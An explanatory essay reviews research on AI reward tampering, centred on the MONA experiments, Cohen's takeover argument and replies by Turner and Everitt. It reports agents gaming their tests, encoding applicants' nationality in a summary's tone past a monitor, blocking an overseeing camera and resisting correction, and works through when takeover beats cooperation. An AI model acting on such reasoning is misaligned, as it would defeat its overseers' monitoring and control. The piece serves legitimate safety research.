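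Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same feedback. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. The ordinary agent's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

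The tests determine the reward for the program, so an agent that makes them trivial is tampering with its reward process. A horizon of two steps was enough for this.

In another environment, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first summarized the application, while a monitor penalized any reference to nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the researchers' data, the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the right answer, but their finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

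The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, in a more doubtful tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

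Early in training, an untrained copy of the model could read the ordinary agent's slanted summaries almost as well as the agent itself could. Later the agent did considerably better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated.

One run suggests that the monitor didn't teach the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone instead of mentioning it openly. The researchers suspect the model was disinclined to mention it from the start.

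These experiments show that language models can learn to corrupt their own scoring when they can do so within one short task. They are not evidence that a model would attempt a takeover, because the models had no reward to protect after the second step and no operators to escape from, and the researchers had deliberately left them opportunities to tamper. The models also did not need to have reward as their goal, since a habit of writing easy tests would earn the same score.

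An agent with an incentive to scheme may still not learn to do so in training. In another environment, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of coordinating, including hints hidden in the size of a bid, but always returned to ordinary bidding. The researchers blame the training setup and left this environment out of their main results.

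### Blocking the camera

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy version of the situation in Cohen's argument. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The camera works as an off switch, so an agent that blocks it is disabling something that would end its supply of reward, as Cohen expects a reward maximizer to do.

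In a version with small neural networks, the two training methods gave opposite results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released data.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove the trick from an agent that already uses it, as well as steer an agent away from discovering it.

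To study the effect of the horizon, the researchers used an exact planning method and varied the number of steps it counted from 1 to the full 50. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. A made-up example shows why. Suppose each box pushed in earns 1 and each move loses 0.01. Pushing one box in takes 6 moves and earns 0.94. Blocking the camera and pushing both in takes 20 moves and earns 1.80, but the first box goes in only at move 14. An agent that counts only 10 moves expects to lose 0.10 by following this second plan, so it prefers the first, while an agent that counts 20 prefers the second.

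The safe horizon depends on the length of the shortest scheme for tampering with the reward. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead without hacking. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how long the shortest scheme was and would have to guess cautiously.

When the researchers added random errors to the approval, one-step agents failed at the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and even with large errors they found horizons at which the agent did well without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, although it blocked the camera less than an agent with very inaccurate approval did.

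### When approval depends on results

An overseer who can't predict how useful a step will be may want to see its results before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and scored the summary by the outcome. The agent still optimized only one step, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would pick up the applicant's nationality. The hack returned because the first step's score now included the second step's payoff.

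They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, overseers let the whole task play out and reward each step for the actual result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect that overseers will often do best to predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues from there, without observing what it does next.

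Having someone more capable make the prediction carries its own risk. If the loan agent's overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack.

### Does approval only move the problem to the overseer?

AI safety researchers were debating this idea in 2020, well before the MONA experiments. Critics objected that approval requires far more of the overseer than reward does. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won a game, but only a very strong player can judge each move as it is played. If an agent is to become better than its overseers, they may be unable to recognize its best moves.

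The critics also doubted that approval was any safer. For every approval function A there is a reward function

R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A far-sighted agent that maximizes R makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximizes A. The reward for each step subtracts the value of the best next action, and the agent gets that amount back when it takes the next action, so the long-run value of an action comes out as exactly A. If the far-sighted agent seeks power, so does the myopic one.

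Defenders replied that this equivalence shows very little. Every policy, even one that chooses actions at random, is the best policy for some reward function, so having an equivalent reward function doesn't distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones. They were more concerned about the effects of small mistakes by designers. A far-sighted agent may work hard to reach a state that the designers accidentally overvalued, while a mistake in approval may only make one action look better than it is. In a boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each turn of the boat probably wouldn't have approved.

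The critics answered with the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the overseer imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda can persuade the overseer, who then approves the first paragraph. An overseer who can't foresee that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but also can't judge an agent that builds a rocket, where the choice of a bolt may matter only months later. Defenders hoped to avoid this problem by using overseers more capable than the agent, such as people helped by several AI systems.

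Some of the mathematics in *MONA* supports the critics. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the best long-run reward that can follow an action, MONA finds the best policy for the task's reward. In Camera Dropbox, where the reward is flawed, that policy is to block the camera. The agent in the experiments didn't learn to do this because its approval came from a policy that pushes in only one box, as the designers wanted.

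They also prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. So an overseer doesn't have to be able to do everything the agent can. Approval moves much of the problem to the overseer but makes part of it easier, because the overseer only has to avoid giving high approval to the steps that prepare a hack and doesn't have to detect the hack itself.

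Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with an overseer that had to learn from examples. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the agent's reward was the difference. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to the short training run, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because the agent mostly failed at the task, the result gives little indication of whether it would hack once it became competent.

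### Why MONA gives no guarantee

MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. The programming agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to combine MONA with better ways of supervising single steps.

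A short horizon also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model might have a goal that extends beyond the episode for other reasons, such as the character its developers tried to give it, and might then pursue a long scheme that its training never rewarded.

An agent can also start a hack by accident. Suppose a hack takes 20 steps and the agent considers only the next ten. If the first ten happen to earn a good reward on their own, the agent will take them, and the rest of the hack will then lie within its horizon. The researchers think an agent is very unlikely to find a dangerous long-term scheme this way, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a given horizon rules out all longer hacks. Looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward, either. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps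 ahead earns −91.

MONA also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended watching for hacks and correcting the reward when hacks appeared. They proposed MONA for much more capable agents.

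The MONA paper warns against using a monitor's output as a reward signal in ordinary training. Suppose an agent being trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalize the agent each time. The agent might then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to compress the code unless that looked useful to the overseer.

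Designers must also decide how much an agent may do in one step. In a conversation, a step might be a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable harm in a single step. A weak agent might be allowed quite long steps, but they don't know how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman one.

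## What have critics replied, and does the horizon matter to their objections?

The language models in the MONA experiments may have learned a habit of writing trivial tests without wanting reward, and some of Cohen's critics expect something similar of advanced agents. They argue that reinforcement learning shapes what an agent does without making reward its aim, so an agent might understand where its reward comes from and still not pursue it. This objection doesn't depend on the horizon, because such an agent could plan very far ahead without wanting to hold a 1 in front of the camera.

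### Reward that shapes an agent without becoming its aim

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Cohen's agent is one, since it would rather have the camera see a 1 than the box show a 1. Turner doubts that training will usually produce such agents.

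Turner's objection rests on how training changes a network. Suppose people train a robot to put trash in a can, and press a button whenever it succeeds. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations behind the success, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. At first the robot knows nothing about the button, so none of its successes come from thinking about it, and the updates create no desire to have it pressed. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner asks why it would press the button even then, since its decisions still come from computations about trash.

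Turner argues that training for high reward need not select for agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that want anything else that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also favors agents that want to reach red objects. Cohen starts from a similar ambiguity, because his distal and proximal models both fit every past reward, but he expects a capable agent to notice the ambiguity and run a test. Turner expects the agent to have settled on an aim before it can notice.

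Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy that gets the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to real agents, because the proofs require more exploration than a real agent could survive. He agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and take over its reward, but he doesn't expect trained systems to approach AIXI as they improve. A note added in 2023 limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world.

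*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post that restates part of Turner's essay, questions a common story about deception in which people reward a model when they approve of its actions, and the model learns to fool them to get more reward. This story assumes that the model receives reward and wants it. On Hear This Idea, an interviewer explained the alternative, selection, by comparing it to dog breeding. Instead of giving treats, a breeder breeds from the dog in each litter that does best at a task. Later dogs get better at the task without ever learning that anyone is choosing. A commenter on the post warned against thinking only about selection, because training makes repeated small changes to an existing model rather than picking one from among all possible models.

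### Cohen's answer from video games

Cohen replies that an agent can't be extremely good at getting reward in general without trying to get it. He grants that narrow cases are different, since a program that wants only to win at chess can collect as much reward as one that wants the reward for winning. But an agent playing his series of unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success.

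In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen describes putting this case to his critics on Twitter. They answered that people handle new games without aiming at reward, by starting with expectations about what success looks like and revising them. Cohen replied that, where reward measures success, this is the same as aiming at reward. He added that an agent that had found the strategy effective in new games should at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too.

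Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is about words. When he says that an agent believes reward comes only from winning at chess, and somebody else says that it just wants to win, they are describing the same agent, which in his terms is certain of the distal model. He says the critics make a good case that an agent would consider the distal model, but then assume that it would consider nothing else. An agent that ignored the proximal model would need a large bias against it, contrary to his third assumption.

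He also expects such a bias to make an agent less capable. Suppose a game rewards an agent for reaching a star, which is always on the right of the screen until the agent meets a level where it is on the left. On the podcast, Cohen said that a rational agent would try whichever explanation of its past rewards seemed more plausible, and change its behavior immediately if no reward followed. An agent that kept running to the right would have failed to keep considering the other explanation. He conceded that an agent that no longer sees its reward cannot correct itself in this way, and neither can many systems deployed today.

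### Can an agent learn new means and keep its final goals?

Readers of Cohen's essay replied that an advanced agent might well think of the proximal model and still not pursue the signal. One imagined a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but avoids them because they would change what the monk cares about. Similarly, an agent could use the score to learn how to play while its reason for playing, such as competitiveness, stayed the same.

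Cohen answered that the agent's ultimate reasons don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict that he would go to jail even if we didn't know why he wanted to get in. Similarly, if an agent revises its idea of success to match the reward it observes and then pursues success, it satisfies the argument's assumptions whatever its motive.

This answer is less convincing if the player can cheat. Suppose a command sets the displayed score to its maximum. A player whose goal is the score will use the command, while a player who treats the score as evidence about how to win will ignore it, because a score set that way isn't evidence about winning. Another commenter observed that this second player acts like a reward maximizer only if "reward" means what the player would have received without cheating. If the command never turns up, the two players could behave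 identically through 50 attempts at each of a hundred games. The example therefore shows that a capable agent must attend to the score, but not that it would prefer a high score to winning when it has to choose, which Cohen's argument also requires.

Training could create that preference if the agent used the command by accident and the resulting reward strengthened the habit. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict how pressing the button would affect it.

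Turner's agent has to look ahead to resist the button. It declines because it foresees becoming an agent that cares about the button and no longer puts trash away. Suppose the robot normally puts away one bag per step, and pressing the button would drop two bags into the can at once but end its interest in trash. If it counts only the next step, it presses, because it gets two bags instead of one. Over ten steps, pressing would get it two bags instead of ten, so a robot that looks that far ahead refuses.

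With a long horizon, though, Turner's agent might also take control of the reward process. The essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. It would have no use for a piece of paper with a 1 on it, but the people who could press the button would still be an obstacle. The disagreement makes a clearer practical difference at a short horizon, where Cohen's agent would still hold up the paper, but Turner's wouldn't want the reward or have a distant future to protect.

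### The comparison with people and evolution

Turner supports the objection with two facts about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well an organism passes on its genes, including through relatives), but most people don't plan their lives around it. People also learn from reward signals in the brain, but most don't make those signals their main goal. Turner thinks some people do value such signals for their own sake, and so doesn't rule out an AI that does.

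Cohen objects that the second comparison works only if human goals come from reinforcement learning alone. Much of what infants do is innate, and many people remember being attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded it. If many human goals are innate, we should expect people not to pursue reward at all costs, and their example is weak evidence about an agent trained only on reward. Cohen suspects that we even have innate defenses against some shortcuts. People who are already full could still enjoy the taste of food by chewing it and spitting it out, but they find the idea disgusting and pointless.

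The critics had argued that genes could hardly specify a goal such as avoiding death, because the concept of death forms in an unpredictable place in each brain and the genome can't specify in advance where to attach a motive to it. Cohen answers that the genome evidently solves this problem for sexual attraction, however hard it seems.

One reader thought Cohen had misunderstood the critics, whose theory includes reward circuits that genes build into the brain as well as learning by prediction, and so doesn't treat the brain as a pure reinforcement learner. This narrows the disagreement to whether genes specify goals themselves or mostly the rewards from which people learn their goals. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, argues that people are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the others from feedback. If so, innate drives explain less than Cohen supposes, and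 people remain an example of capable learners who mostly don't live for reward. But people are only one species, and Cohen's argument is about agents that are far better at getting reward than any person could be.

Cohen has a different reply about evolution. On Hear This Idea, he said that people are fairly good but not excellent at passing on their genes, because evolution is a slow and crude way to optimize and is still under way. Sperm banks, for example, offer an easy way to have many more children, but evolution has not had time to adapt people to them. Evolution can act only on what happens to real organisms. A computer can use a learned model of the world to generate imaginary situations, including some in which an old habit no longer brings reward, and can correct the agent's policy before any of them occurs.

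This is a good reason not to use evolution to predict the results of every training method. But it applies to methods that use such a model, and Turner's essay, as amended, is about methods that don't. The imaginary situations would also push an agent toward tampering only if some of them offered a chance to tamper and the model predicted that tampering would bring reward.

The horizon has little to do with this dispute, which is about how a learner acquires its aims. Either route could give an agent an aim that covers the next minute or the next century. The horizon matters only to the reasons people have for refusing an addictive drug, because someone who cared about nothing beyond the next hour would lack many of them.

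### Judging plans by the current reward function

Other researchers accept that an agent may aim at reward, and try to design agents that gain nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues analyze several such designs. (Hutter co-authored both their paper and the 2022 article.) One idea, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves, is to have the agent judge every future situation by its current reward function.

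Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state s, where θ stands for the settings of the reward function. An ordinary agent at step k maximizes

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

The agent can raise this sum by changing the later settings. In the alternative design, it maximizes

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

The current settings θₖ are already fixed when the agent chooses its action. Its current reward function therefore gives a low score to a future in which the agent rewrites that function so that everything earns the maximum and then neglects its task.

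An agent of this kind may still resist correction. If it expects new settings to change its later actions, it will judge those actions to be mistakes by its present standards and try to prevent the change. Designers can avoid this by having the agent plan as though it will always keep its current settings, even though people may change them. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a change.

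Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of their diamond game. The reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip either sign by stepping on a special tile. If it visits the user's tile, the user corrects both signs. The table also includes a "direct learner", which treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants.

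| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both signs to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses current function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses current function, ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |
| Direct learner that trusts the user | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

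The third agent is safe from this kind of tampering even with a long horizon, provided two conditions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on the function's later settings. The first condition could fail if others can inspect the function, because an agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

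A short horizon helps in some cases but not others. Suppose two diamonds in the goal area each count −1, and an ordinary agent is next to the tile that flips their sign. Even if it counts only the next reward or two, it will step on the tile to turn −2 into +2. But the second agent in the table loses its reason to avoid the user if it counts only the next reward, because a correction can change only what the agent does afterwards.

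### Fake diamonds on the lens

The reward function may also receive false information. In another version of the game, the agent sees only a few tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to that view, which is the same thing Cohen's agent does with the piece of paper. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function counts the fake diamonds too.

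Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is a reward function that could take in the agent's entire history and give reward only if the agent has followed a course of action that does the task properly. They admit that a function that rewards a single course of action would be little use, because programming the agent to follow it would usually be easier. The second, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that remembers taping up pictures of diamonds should believe that the diamonds it sees are fake, however real they look.

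For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's model stores 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behavior. Designers must keep the function consistent with how the model stores beliefs, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

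Cohen objects that this remedy requires a known environment. Designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand, which nobody can do. Without the remedy, he expects the agent to create other agents that gain power and feed its reward function whatever observations score highest. He is less worried about the agent changing the function itself. If designers give a planning agent its reward function, the agent doesn't need to model the function, so it never predicts that an action could alter it.

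Everitt and colleagues require less than Cohen describes. They allow for unknown environments, provided that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. But the second condition is much harder to meet when the agent has learned its model, because nobody decided in advance which part of it would represent diamonds. If the reward function is instead trained on examples, it may learn to recognize whatever made people approve, and the ambiguity between the distal and proximal models returns.

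Shortening the horizon doesn't settle this dispute, because a fake diamond raises the very next reward. A shorter horizon does weaken Cohen's prediction about helper agents that gain power, because these helpers matter only to an agent that counts the rewards they would later protect. Everitt and colleagues assume episodes of finite length for mathematical convenience, and say that their arguments never strongly depend on this assumption.

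### Agents that stop seeing their reward

Cohen later described an exception to the 2022 argument, an agent that stops seeing its reward and tries to maximize what it would have received. The argument does not apply to this agent because no experiment can decide between its two models. Cohen acknowledges that he could have stated separately that a test must exist. He instead counts the case as a failure of the fourth assumption, reasoning that an impossible experiment has infinite cost.

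If the agent gives the proximal model probability p, it should maximize the weighted average

p × (reward under the proximal model) + (1 − p) × (reward under the distal model)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither model can outweigh the other by predicting enormous rewards. The table gives invented rewards per step for three plans in the magic box example, with p = 0.5.

| Plan | Proximal model | Distal model | Average |
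|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number on the box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Guard a 1 in front of the camera and neglect the box | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Guard the 1 and also raise the number on the box | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.945 |

The agent chooses to do both. With these numbers it would do so for any p above about 9 percent, as long as it wasn't certain of the proximal model. If it were certain, it would gain nothing from the box and have no reason to leave people the resources they need.

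None of this requires a short horizon. If each plan takes effect at once, its total reward over ten steps or ten million is its average reward per step times the number of steps, so plans rank the same at any horizon. The agent still takes control of the camera, and with a long horizon it may still take over the world to protect the paper. But it also still has a reason to make the world good. A shorter horizon would reduce its interest in a takeover, but it has that reason whatever the horizon.

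The timing of the cut-off does matter, because an agent that expected its rewards to disappear, and planned far beyond that point, would have a reason to test the two models while it still could. Cohen describes a design of Everitt's that avoids this problem. In this design, the agent works out what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy that people know to be safe, and bases its beliefs about its goal only on those. The safe policy never covers the camera, so the agent's own tests can't change how likely it thinks each model is. But Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

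Cohen discusses two other designs that limit what an agent can learn about its goal. In Rohin Shah's, the agent assumes that somebody had arranged the world to promote some goal before the agent started, and it tries to infer the goal from that arrangement. In Dylan Hadfield-Menell's, the agent assumes that designers picked its training rewards from a limited set of options, as a guide to an unseen reward function that they really cared about. If every option gives 0.8 in some state, the agent learns nothing from receiving 0.8 there. Cohen has struggled to say how designers should specify that set. He thinks Everitt's proposal is the most likely of the three to work as intended, although computing it may be impractical.

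### How the dispute has developed

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a simple agent may, like the one Turner describes, merely associate high reward with doing what people ask, but it predicts that a smarter one would see that it could control the reward itself. It adds that the smarter agent might even stop caring about the rewards it gets before a takeover, except to avoid suspicion. This last prediction holds only if the horizon is very long. If preparation takes 1,000 steps, that is a thousandth of a million-step horizon but half of a 2,000-step one, so an agent with the shorter horizon would lose too much by ignoring the rewards from those steps.

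Turner still rejects the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, but now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Turner's 2022 argument assumed that an agent begins training with no concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also includes stories in which clever AIs seek reward, which the models may imitate. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. In an experiment Turner cites, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in far less than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This result fits Turner's view, but it covers only one model in one setting and doesn't establish the model's goals.

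Other critics of Turner's essay say that it covers too few kinds of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post asking for proofs or experiments on the question, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is clearest for programs that search through possible futures for the one with the most reward. Turner had already made an exception for agents with hand-built planners, but doubted that such agents would lead to general intelligence. Cohen's argument applies most directly to agents that plan with a learned model, so the dispute depends partly on whether developers will build them.

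Reward might also become an agent's aim because training removes its other motives. Redwood Research compares an AI that wants reward for its own sake with a schemer, which seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal. The schemer must also reason about when to stop seeking reward. If it never uses that reasoning during training, it might lose it and come to want reward for its own sake. This would support Cohen's claim that advanced agents aim at reward, but it would also remove one source of long horizons, the schemer's long-term goal. The resulting agent could still want reward over all time, or only until the end of the episode.

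The difference matters for a proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* that developers give some AIs what they want. If an AI only wants a grader to assign its behavior a high score, developers can provide that score at almost no expense. Whether this would satisfy Cohen's agent depends on its horizon. Suppose developers give it the maximal reward of 1 per step, with a one-in-100,000 chance at each step that the rewards end for good. The agent could instead attempt an immediate takeover, with a 95 percent chance of securing maximal reward permanently and a 5 percent chance of getting nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the expected reward is about 995 for cooperation and 950 for takeover. Over a million steps, it is about 100,000 for cooperation and 950,000 for takeover. Takeover becomes the better option at a horizon of roughly 10,000 steps, even though developers are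 already giving the agent as much reward as they can.

Some critics doubt that advanced AI will have lasting goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that people's power to override an AI puts any goal that persists over time at a disadvantage, discusses several versions of this doubt. One is that current systems may have no settled objectives, only personas that change with the context. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that agents whose goals people write in ordinary language are less likely to pursue a hidden substitute. Eric Drexler suggests that advanced AI could arrive as a set of services that each do a bounded task and carry no goals over to the next.

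Cohen claims that nobody knows how to turn the sentence "make the world better" into a program that selects actions as intended. Language models do now act on written instructions. But reinforcement learning also shapes their responses, so it is still unclear whether they have learned to do what the instruction means or whatever earns approval.

Drexler's proposal targets the long horizon itself. *The Veto Variable* replies that market pressure favors persistent agents, but concedes that its argument applies only where goals persist from one episode to the next. Cohen's argument that an agent would take over doesn't require goals to persist across episodes, because a single episode could be long enough for a takeover. If every service's task and goals ended before it could benefit from a takeover, services might still tamper with their reward, but they would have no reason to keep control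 of it.
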